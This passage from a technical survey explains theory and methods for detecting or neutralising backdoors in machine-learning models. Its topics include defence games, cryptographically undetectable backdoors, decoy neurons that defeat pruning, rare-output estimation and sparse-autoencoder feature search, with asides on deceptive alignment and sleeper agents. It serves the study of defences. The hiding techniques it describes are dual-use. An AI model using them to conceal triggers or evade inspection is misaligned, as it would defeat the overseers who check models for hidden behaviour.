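Real attackers choose their triggers, so defending is easier in the game than in practice. The game also doesn't cover a trigger unlike anything in D, such as a sticker that never appears in ordinary photographs.

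### A defender with unlimited time

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Functions that return 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it can give a single number either label, but they can't return 1 on 3 and 0 on 7, so d is 1. Functions that return 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it can label two numbers in all four ways, but they can't label three increasing numbers 1, 0, 1, so d is 2.

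Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can reach is

$$
\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)
$$

Here Θ(dε) means a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. The proof shows that some strategy always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or one half if that is larger, since guessing always gives one half. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects at most one input in a million, the best strategy therefore wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If the backdoor may affect one input in a thousand, no strategy can guarantee more than 50.05%.

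Rarer backdoors are thus easier to detect in this game, whereas a tester who samples inputs at random needs more tests to find them. Unlike the tester, the defender may already have the trigger and only has to notice that the function behaves oddly on it. An inflexible class contains few functions that can behave differently on just a tiny fraction of inputs, and those functions look strange.

A more flexible function class helps the attacker. If the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and each input has probability at most ε, the attacker can label them at random to get f, then flip the trigger's label to get f*. The labels of f* look as random as those of f, so the defender can only guess which function it was given.

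The strategy that achieves 1 − 15dε relearns the function from its own outputs:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Give these examples to a learning procedure, and have it predict the label of the suspect input.
3. Repeat this many times with new random inputs.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer on the suspect input.

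When ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes any input on which f and f* disagree is at most 20%, so most samples have the same labels the clean function would give them, and the vote corrects for the rest. A prediction from clean examples is wrong with probability at most d divided by the sample size, or 0.5% for d = 1,000. Larger samples would improve the predictions but would more often include a label that the attacker has changed.

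This settles what is possible in principle, but the learning procedure in the proof takes exponential time. A faster one can replace it if the class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a function with as small an error as the user asks for. Every such class is also efficiently defendable.

For large neural networks, the guarantee is weak even if running time is ignored. If a network had a VC dimension of ten billion, 1 − 15dε would exceed one half only for backdoors that affect fewer than about one in 300 billion inputs.

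Christiano and colleagues also analyse a strategy that picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those that mostly agree with the one received, and checks whether the two give the same answer on the suspect input. This avoids relearning the function, and the guarantee is almost as good. They hope that random changes to a network's weights, like those in functional attribution, could approximate this strategy with little computation.

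### Deep leaves in decision trees

For decision trees, the defender can detect a backdoor without any learning, by checking how rarely the tree uses the path that produced the answer. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right depending on the value, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Suppose a tree over four bits simply returns the first bit. An attacker who wants a different answer on the input 1011 could use this tree instead:

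    bit 1?
      0: answer 0
      1: bit 2?
           1: answer 1
           0: bit 3?
                0: answer 1
                1: bit 4?
                     0: answer 1
                     1: answer 0    (only 1011 arrives here)

The changed answer is at the end of a long path because the tree has to test every bit to single out one input. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by testing k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defence computes the depth k of the leaf that the suspect input reaches and rejects the input if k is too large.

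An honest tree seldom triggers a false alarm because it has a limited number of leaves. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. Each leaf that deep receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, or about one in a million. A random input therefore reaches one of them with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.095%.

To see why the defence catches backdoors, let k be the trigger's depth in the original tree and k* its depth in the backdoored tree. Every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees gets the same two answers as the trigger, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs. The two paths together fix at most k + k* bits, which means that at least a share 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs follow both. The attacker may change the answer on at most a share ε, so

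$$
2^{-(k+k^*)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k + k^* \ge \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}
$$

If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, the two depths add up to at least 40. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so the trigger has only about a 0.095% chance of being deeper than 19 in that tree. Otherwise, its depth in the backdoored tree is at least 21, and the defender rejects it. Each kind of error therefore has a probability of at most about 0.1%.

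In general, for trees with at most s leaves, Christiano and colleagues reject an input if 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. They prove that each error has a probability of at most δ if ε < δ²/s². In the example, δ/s is 2⁻²⁰ and ε equals δ²/s², but the argument still works because depths are whole numbers.

The defence takes about as long as running the tree once and uses no inputs other than the one being checked. It is a simple case of mechanistic anomaly detection because it evaluates an answer by the path that produced it. A rare branch is visible in a tree because each path is a separate piece of the computation, and the path's length shows how often the tree uses it.

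The guarantee requires the bits to be independent, as they are when all inputs are equally likely. If twenty bits always matched one another in real data, a path that tested all of them could carry half of all inputs and still look rare. The backdoor also has to be extremely narrow, since 2⁻⁴⁰ is less than one in a trillion. If a backdoor affected one input in a million, the inequality would allow a depth of ten in both trees, which is normal for a tree with 1,000 leaves.

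### A rare branch made of busy parts

The obvious way to extend this idea is to check every component of a computation and raise an alarm if any of them receives a rare combination of inputs. A counterexample by Thomas Read, which Christiano and colleagues include in their paper, shows how this can fail. It uses Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND and OR. With four bits, the original formula is

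$$
f = x_4 \text{ AND } x_3
$$

and the backdoored one is

$$
f^* = \Big(\big((x_1 \text{ OR } (x_4 \text{ AND } x_2)) \text{ AND } x_2\big) \text{ OR } (x_4 \text{ AND } x_3)\Big) \text{ AND } x_3
$$

The two formulas disagree only on 1110, where f gives 0 and f* gives 1. The same pattern works for any number of bits, so with 40 bits they would disagree on one input in a trillion. Yet every AND and OR gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked the gates one by one would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

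Multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent formula:

$$
f^* = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 \text{ AND } x_3) \text{ OR } (x_4 \text{ AND } x_3)
$$

With n bits, the first bracket becomes a test of whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1, which is true for one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. The rare branch is now a separate part that a monitor could watch. So whether someone can find a branch may depend on how the computation is written, even when the function is the same. The Latin trigger that works through a language model's ordinary French components poses a similar difficulty.

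Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence could rewrite formulas first, but they don't know whether an efficient defence for formulas exists. One would be interesting because formulas are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, so the defence would have to do something other than relearn the function. They would also prefer this kind of defence for countering deceptive alignment, because if ordinary training made a model deceptive, a replacement trained on its outputs could become deceptive too. A method that recognises how the model concludes that it is in training wouldn't have this weakness.

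### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Proofs show that detection is infeasible for more general computations. Besides the result for the defence game, the main proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). "Efficient" in the table means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

| Source | What has the backdoor | The checker's access | Assumption | What no efficient checker can do |
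|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Boolean circuits of polynomial size | Full description and the suspect input | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Win the defence game noticeably more often than by guessing |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | A classifier from any training method | Queries only | One-way functions exist | Tell the backdoored classifier from the original |
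| Goldwasser and colleagues | A network trained with random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell the network from an honestly trained one |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | A network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard | Tell the network from an honestly trained one |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, many-dimensional grid, and cryptographers use them to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random-looking data varies slightly more along one hidden direction with few non-zero entries.

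Undetectability has an exact meaning here. If A is any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored", then

$$
\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{clean model}) = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)
$$

where negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. The two probabilities are the test's detection rate and its false positive rate. If they are almost equal at every threshold, the ROC-AUC is almost exactly 0.5.

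Each proof shows that a successful detector would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. In the results for checkers who have the weights, the training method uses many random numbers, and the attacker replaces them with numbers that are supposed to be indistinguishable from random ones. Suppose a detector flagged 60% of the backdoored networks and 40% of the clean ones. Someone with numbers of unknown origin could train a network with them, run the detector on it, and tell better than chance whether the numbers were random. If no efficient method can do this, as cryptographers assume, the detector can't exist.

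Only someone with the attacker's secret key should be able to find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. This holds whether a checker can only query the model or can also read its weights, although the weights might reveal that the model contains something suspicious. Trigger inversion would therefore fail on such a model, but weight analysis might not.

The proof for circuits uses a series of intermediate cases between the clean function and the backdoored one. A defender who could tell those two functions apart could also tell apart some neighbouring pair in the series. But each neighbouring pair differs only in a way that one of the proof's assumptions makes undetectable.

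In that case, the only limit is computing time. A circuit that takes a million bits to describe belongs to a class with a VC dimension of at most a million. If the circuit has 100 input bits and a backdoor on a single input, ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the voting strategy would win practically every time but take far too long to run.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a similar result for pre-trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. They argue that distinguishing their backdoored weights from the original weights plus random noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA.

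These guarantees don't cover a checker who can compare the weights with a trusted copy of the exact original, since that would reveal even changes that look like noise. The results about weights also don't rule out detection at run time. With random Fourier features, anyone who sees a triggered input next to its untriggered version can work out how to trigger the backdoor on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues give the defender a suspect input in their game because some backdoors can't be detected from the model alone.

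### How many queries a trigger search needs

Cryptographic results assume limited computing time, but a checker who works through a vendor's interface may run out of queries first. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) ask how many queries it takes to find any working trigger, not necessarily the attacker's own. They allow unlimited computation between queries and assume that the checker knows the target label and has a list of candidate triggers.

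The simplest method tries candidates at random. If a share ρ of them work, it needs about

$$
L = \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}
$$

candidates to succeed with probability 1 − δ, and it has to test each one on several inputs to estimate its attack success rate. Suppose one candidate in a thousand works, every candidate's success rate is at least 20 percentage points above or below the required level, and the checker accepts a 5% chance of failure. By Hwang and Seok's formulas, 3,689 candidates with 158 inputs each are enough, which comes to about 583,000 queries.

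A checker who chooses each query based on earlier answers can do much better, but how much better depends on how much information the unsuccessful triggers give. Hwang and Seok constructed two collections of H possible backdoored models. Every candidate trigger has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two collections, and every query returns each label equally often overall. In the first collection, the labels returned by unsuccessful triggers split the remaining possibilities in half. In the second, each query can distinguish at most one possibility from the rest.

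| Possible models (H) | First collection | Second collection | Either collection, if the checker learns only whether the target label appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

Each entry is the number of queries the best possible strategy needs in the worst case. In general, this is log₂(2H/3) for the first collection, H/3 − 1 for the second (for H ≥ 12) and H − 1 for the last column. Hwang and Seok trained image classifiers that behave like the models in the three smaller cases and confirmed the predicted numbers.

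Both collections are artificial, and no real checker has a complete list of the models an attacker might have made. But the result shows that a backdoor's attack success rate doesn't determine how hard it is to find a working trigger. It also gives a practical reason to record the label each failed candidate produces, not just that it failed.

### What this leaves open for ordinarily trained networks

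None of the proofs shows that backdoors in ordinary networks are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues' results for checkers with access to the weights apply to networks in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer is trained. In practical networks, gradient descent changes all the random starting weights, and nobody has shown that a backdoor of this type would survive and remain hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network could still be obscure in a less formal way. They also point out that a developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to find a trigger hidden in the finished network.

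Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a positive result for defenders when attackers influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The trigger can be any condition on the input, but the network has to learn it from examples. A defender who had as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, could run the same training procedure and learn the condition equally well. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning. To get cryptographic protection for a trigger, an attacker would therefore have to tamper with the weights, the random numbers or some other part of the process.

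Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in a secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished new triggered lists from untriggered ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new ones. Keeping the condition secret was therefore not enough to prevent detection when the condition was easy to learn.

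The result also held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The backdoored models' accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

This offers only limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples that contain the trigger. A defender who has the model can label any input by running it, provided that the target behaviour is easy to recognise, but still has to find inputs that activate the backdoor. If the trigger is a password of five random tokens, a handful of prompts containing it would reveal it, but a defender without any would have far too many possibilities to try. Kaneko states this limitation clearly and treats the search for examples as a separate problem.

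One experiment combined the two problems. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt, and PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method for text classifiers, proposed inputs likely to contain them. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO was also given the exact target phrase, which made its task easier.

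### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

If a checker can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may still be possible to make any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) discuss several options. One is for the customer to demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it doesn't help customers who rely on the provider to decide how to train the model.

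Further training might also disrupt a backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent. A customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, though.

Another option is smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many copies of the input, each with a little noise added. Similar inputs then get almost the same output, so a trigger that changes the input only slightly can't change the output much. The customer has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows how much noise the customer adds can use a larger change.

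Smoothing also fails if the attacker targets a particular input instead of altering inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to select returns for audit. The supplier could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. It could also make the model pass every similar return, so averaging over similar returns wouldn't help.

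The 2024 paper compares its alternative with hand washing, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. The method builds on a technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 38 + 45, a user can pick a random number, such as 71, and have the program compute 38 + 71 and 45 − 71. Modulo 100, the correct results are 9 and 74. The user then has the program add 9 and 74 and gets 83, the right answer, without ever entering 38 + 45. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with different random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly be right.

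The same idea can work on a model if the correct answers follow a known pattern. Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2, but a backdoor makes the model answer 90 instead of 17 at x = 5. The model's answers at x = 1 and x = 3 are 5 and 11, and the straight line through them gives 17 at x = 5. For inputs with n features, Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input. The model's answers at both points are probably correct, because a model with more than a small share of ordinary inputs corrupted would fail a simple accuracy test. The method repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results.

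This requires no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, but it loses precision. The two random points usually lie much closer to each other than to the input of interest, so extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to n. Guaranteeing an error of at most δ requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 features, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the final answer. A refined version reduces this loss of precision if the noise in the true labels is harmless, and another version handles polynomials.

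Goldwasser and colleagues can also clean a whole model at once if the correct answers depend on a few simple patterns in the input. With bits written as +1 and −1, the majority vote of three bits is

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)
$$

This has four terms, each with a weight of ½ or −½, however many other bits the input contains. A backdoor that changes 1% of the answers can shift the weight of any term by at most 0.02, so these four terms still stand out. The method uses the suspect model only to find which terms matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, trusted data. The result is practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, which is how Goldwasser and colleagues define security.

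The user can check everything the method assumes about the model by measuring its accuracy on a few random samples. The method also assumes that the correct answers have a known, simple form, which is plausible for some predictions from tables of numbers. Nobody has identified a comparable form for recognising traffic signs or writing code. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

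## Searching for the branch inside a trained network

For tasks such as writing code, where the right answers have no simple form, the checker has to look for the branch in the network itself. A trained network consists of sums and thresholds, without the separate path for each branch that a decision tree has. A rare branch may be just a threshold that a sum seldom exceeds.

### A unit that almost never fires

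Suppose a unit in a language model receives five values, c₁ to c₅. Each is 1 if a certain cue, such as a word or a topic, is present in the prompt and 0 if it is absent. The unit computes

$$
u = \max(0,\; c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5 - 4)
$$

It outputs 1 if all five cues are present and 0 otherwise. If each cue appears independently in 1% of inputs, all five appear together in 0.01⁵ of them, or one in ten billion.

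With a million trusted inputs, the chance that the unit fires at all is about one in 10,000. If it doesn't fire, deleting it leaves every output on the trusted data unchanged. The checker would need about 30 billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it fire.

This unit's output doesn't guide gradient descent either. With three or fewer cues, the sum is below the threshold, so a small change to the input doesn't change the output. But the sum rises with each cue, so a checker who records it before thresholding can see whether a search is getting closer.

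The one-in-ten-billion figure also depends on the cues being independent. If the cues are five words from the same line of a song, the unit fires whenever someone quotes that line.

Rarity alone is not evidence of an attack. Suppose a second unit has the same formula, but its cues identify an obscure lighthouse. When all the cues are present, the unit raises the score for the name of the lighthouse's first keeper. On the trusted data, this unit looks the same as one that makes the model write a command to delete files. The two differ only in their outgoing weights, whose effect in a deep network depends on many later layers.

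### Unused logic on computer chips

Chip designers face a similar problem. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) considers a rogue employee who adds a small circuit to a processor design. The circuit might do nothing until a particular 128-bit value arrives, then switch off access checks. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to contain that value. Such circuits can also come in ready-made blocks that companies license from other firms, much as developers download models.

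One obvious precaution is to make sure that the tests exercise every line of the design. Hicks and colleagues show why this isn't enough with a circuit that has two control bits:

    X   = Good if bit 0 is 0, otherwise Attack
    Y   = Good if bit 1 is 0, otherwise Attack
    Out = X if bit 0 is 0, otherwise Y

Tests with the control bits at 00, 01 and 10 use both options on every line, yet Out always equals Good. Out equals Attack only when the bits are 11. Like Read's Boolean formula, the circuit hides a rare branch among regularly used parts.

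Hicks and colleagues propose unused circuit identification, which looks for circuitry that never affects an output during the tests. It compares pairs of signals where one depends on the other. If the two are equal in every test, a plain wire could replace the logic between them without changing the test results. Here Out equals Good in every test, so the method flags the logic that connects them.

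The flagged circuitry may be legitimate, because tests don't cover everything a processor can do. Hicks and colleagues therefore built BlueChip, which replaces that circuitry with a check that hands control to software whenever the missing part would have been active. The software works out the correct result from the processor's published specification. A false alarm slows the processor somewhat but usually doesn't stop it. BlueChip stopped all three attacks the team tried on a SPARC processor, with little slowdown. A year later, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues showed in *Defeating UCI* that an attacker can design malicious circuits that the identification step doesn't flag.

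FANCI (Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan, 2013) scores each wire by how often changing it would change an output, and it doesn't need test cases. The table shows this calculation for the Attack wire in the circuit above.

| Bit 0 | Bit 1 | Out if Attack is 0 | Out if Attack is 1 | Does Attack matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Good | Good | No |
| 0 | 1 | Good | Good | No |
| 1 | 0 | Good | Good | No |
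| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Attack matters in one row out of four, so its score is 0.25, while Good has a score of 0.75. If the trigger were a 128-bit value, the score for Attack would be 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Scores this close to zero are suspicious. The truth tables of real circuits are too large to evaluate in full, so FANCI estimates the scores from randomly chosen rows.

A checker can apply FANCI's test to a neural network by measuring how often changing a unit would change the output. But FANCI counts all truth-table rows equally, which can be misleading for a network. In the five-cue unit, each cue matters only if the other four are present. That is true in 1 of 16 rows, which looks unremarkable, but at the cues' actual frequencies it happens in only one input in 100 million. The checker therefore needs to know how common different inputs are.

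BlueChip's software fallback doesn't work for a language model, because there is no specification from which software could work out the right answer. If a checker removes the lighthouse unit, the model may lose the fact.

### Pruning dormant neurons

Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their backdoored traffic-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present. A defender can look for such neurons without knowing the trigger:

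1. Run the network on clean data and record the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Remove the neurons one by one, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean data begins to fall noticeably.
4. Train the remaining network further on clean data.

The five-cue unit would be among the first removed, since its average activation on clean data is almost certainly zero. The lighthouse unit would be removed too, and tests on clean data wouldn't reveal the loss. That loss matters more for a language model that people use partly for its knowledge of obscure facts than for a traffic-sign classifier, which has few classes.

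An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that normal inputs also use. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built such an attack. They removed the dormant neurons, trained the backdoor into the rest, then restored the dormant ones as decoys, so that pruning alone removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor.

Step 4 addresses this attack. If the same neurons process clean and triggered images, further training on clean data also changes the weights that the backdoor uses. In the best cases, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The evidence comes from small image and speech classifiers, though, and further training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

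Fine-pruning also doesn't tell the defender whether there was a backdoor. Both backdoored and clean networks contain dormant neurons, so finding some proves nothing.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Another approach starts with the output. If the checker can name an unwanted output, they can ask how likely the model is to produce it, even if no test has ever done so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a simple version of this question. The model always writes its highest-scoring token, and the checker wants to know the probability

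$$
q_t = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M(x) = t\big]
$$

Here t is the unwanted token, M(x) is the token the model writes after input x, and D is a precisely defined distribution of inputs.

Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. To get reference values, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain. The estimation methods were limited to far fewer runs.

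Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution g, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change:

$$
\hat{q}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i)=t]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}
$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the model writes t and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) is the input's original probability. Suppose the checker makes each cue of the five-cue unit appear in half of all inputs instead of 1%. The unit then fires on one input in 32, with a correction factor of (0.01/0.5)⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, each time. The estimate comes to 3.2 × 10⁻⁹/32, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is the true probability, and a few hundred inputs would get close to it.

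The example works because the checker knows which cues to make more common. Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. One adjusts the token probabilities at each position independently, and another changes the input's tokens step by step. If the score doesn't change until the fifth cue is in place, the gradients give both methods little guidance.

Activation extrapolation records a network's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the network would output the target token. It therefore doesn't need to search for inputs that produce the token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the better of the two versions that Wu and Hilton tested, splits each activation vector into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. It then combines each of these parts with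 every remainder, so a thousand recorded vectors yield a million combinations.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain random sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this comparison depended on information a real checker wouldn't have. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. The measure of error in the original study was the Itakura–Saito loss,

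$$
\ell(q,\hat{q}) = \frac{q}{\hat{q}} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat{q}} - 1
$$

which is infinite when the estimate q̂ is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. A checker who knew those probabilities wouldn't need an estimate.

Parulekar and Liu replace the loss with a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate:

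$$
B(q,\hat{q}) = \int_{q}^{\hat{q}} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt
$$

The small constant ε keeps the result finite, and α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises a tenfold underestimate by 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate by 1.4. With α = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal.

They also propose a new estimator, which reaches the rare output in stages. For the five-cue unit, 4.9% of inputs have at least one cue, and 2.0% of those have two or more. The steps to three, four and five cues have probabilities of 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The product of all five probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰, but no step is much rarer than one in 500, so a modest sample is enough to measure each one.

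The estimator applies this to activations in the last layer. It starts with a set of artificial activation vectors and keeps those in which the target's score comes closest to the highest score of any other token. It then copies the vectors it kept, changes the copies at random, and requires a smaller gap between the two scores. It repeats this until the target has the highest score, then multiplies together the fractions kept at each stage.

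On 256 randomly chosen rare tokens, the estimator was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Its artificial combinations include some whose parts would never occur together. Someone checking for a backdoor would probably prefer that bias, since an estimate of zero would be falsely reassuring.

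Both methods depend on the shape of the fitted distribution far from the recorded data. Approximating the number of cues with a normal distribution that has the right mean and variance would put the chance of exceeding 4 at about 10⁻⁷⁰ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. Parulekar and Liu use Student's t-distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. In their tuning tests, normal distributions typically had about five times the loss. Some severe underestimates remained, mostly on one of the eight input distributions. Parulekar and Liu attribute these underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

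These experiments don't involve planted backdoors, and there is reason to expect backdoors to be harder. If a branch never fires on the recorded inputs, it contributes nothing to their last-layer activations, so a distribution fitted to those activations contains no information about it. Wu and Hilton describe a case where searching for inputs also fails. If a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input has a certain value, nobody can efficiently find such an input. But someone who understood the computation could easily calculate the probability of misbehavior, which for one value of a 256-bit hash is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

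### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since turned to estimates that don't require running the model. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, presents the conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the algorithm would rely on an explanation of the network that may be as large as the network.

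For a single unit, such an estimate can be calculated without drawing any samples. If the unit computes max(0, z) and its input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* extends this calculation to a whole network with normally distributed inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers.) The algorithm approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer, starting from a normal distribution and keeping track of the most important deviations from it.

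For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions matched the accuracy of sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. Sampling a million inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸, but with similar computation the algorithm sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. The implementation often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised it for the hardware.

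The researchers also trained a small network on these estimates instead of on examples. This didn't outperform ordinary training, but the Alignment Research Center hopes the approach could eventually make a model avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training data. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), discusses possible benefits for training when rare events dominate the loss.

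None of this works on trained networks yet. Random weights keep the activations close to normally distributed, so a few simple corrections are enough. Training can create dependencies that these corrections leave out. For example, the averages of the five cues and the correlations between pairs of them don't determine how often all five occur together. The researchers suspect that the algorithm will need "advice" about which complicated dependencies to track, updated at each step of training. A checker who receives only the finished model wouldn't have this advice.

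The conjecture is also weaker than a backdoor check would need. The Alignment Research Center says that in the most general case an algorithm can at best match sampling, and ordinary sampling would miss the five-cue unit. The results on rare events in random networks are encouraging because they go beyond matching sampling.

### Looking for a backdoor feature

The five-cue unit has a single purpose, but a real neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector of activations h as a combination of a few features chosen from a large collection:

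$$
f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d
$$

The vector f contains one value per feature, most of them zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise

$$
\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k
$$

averaged over many tokens. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the number of active features small. If this works, each feature represents something recognisable, such as music or quantities. A checker might then hope to find a feature for the trigger or the target behaviour.

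Reese and colleagues tested this idea on two question-answering models from TrojAI. One was clean, and the other gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text it was asked about. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. The features looked sensible, with one for words about past times and another for words about media.

They then collected passages from Wikipedia containing "playfully", passages containing "talkative", and ordinary passages. They used "talkative" as a false trigger because it is about as common as "playfully" but has no special meaning for either model. They compared only the features active on neutral words, such as years, US cities and school subjects, so that differences in subject matter wouldn't distort the results.

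The measure was the overlap between two sets of active features, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in one set of passages and 3, 4, 5 and 6 in another, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. A backdoor feature should reduce the overlap between triggered and ordinary passages in the backdoored model but not in the clean one.

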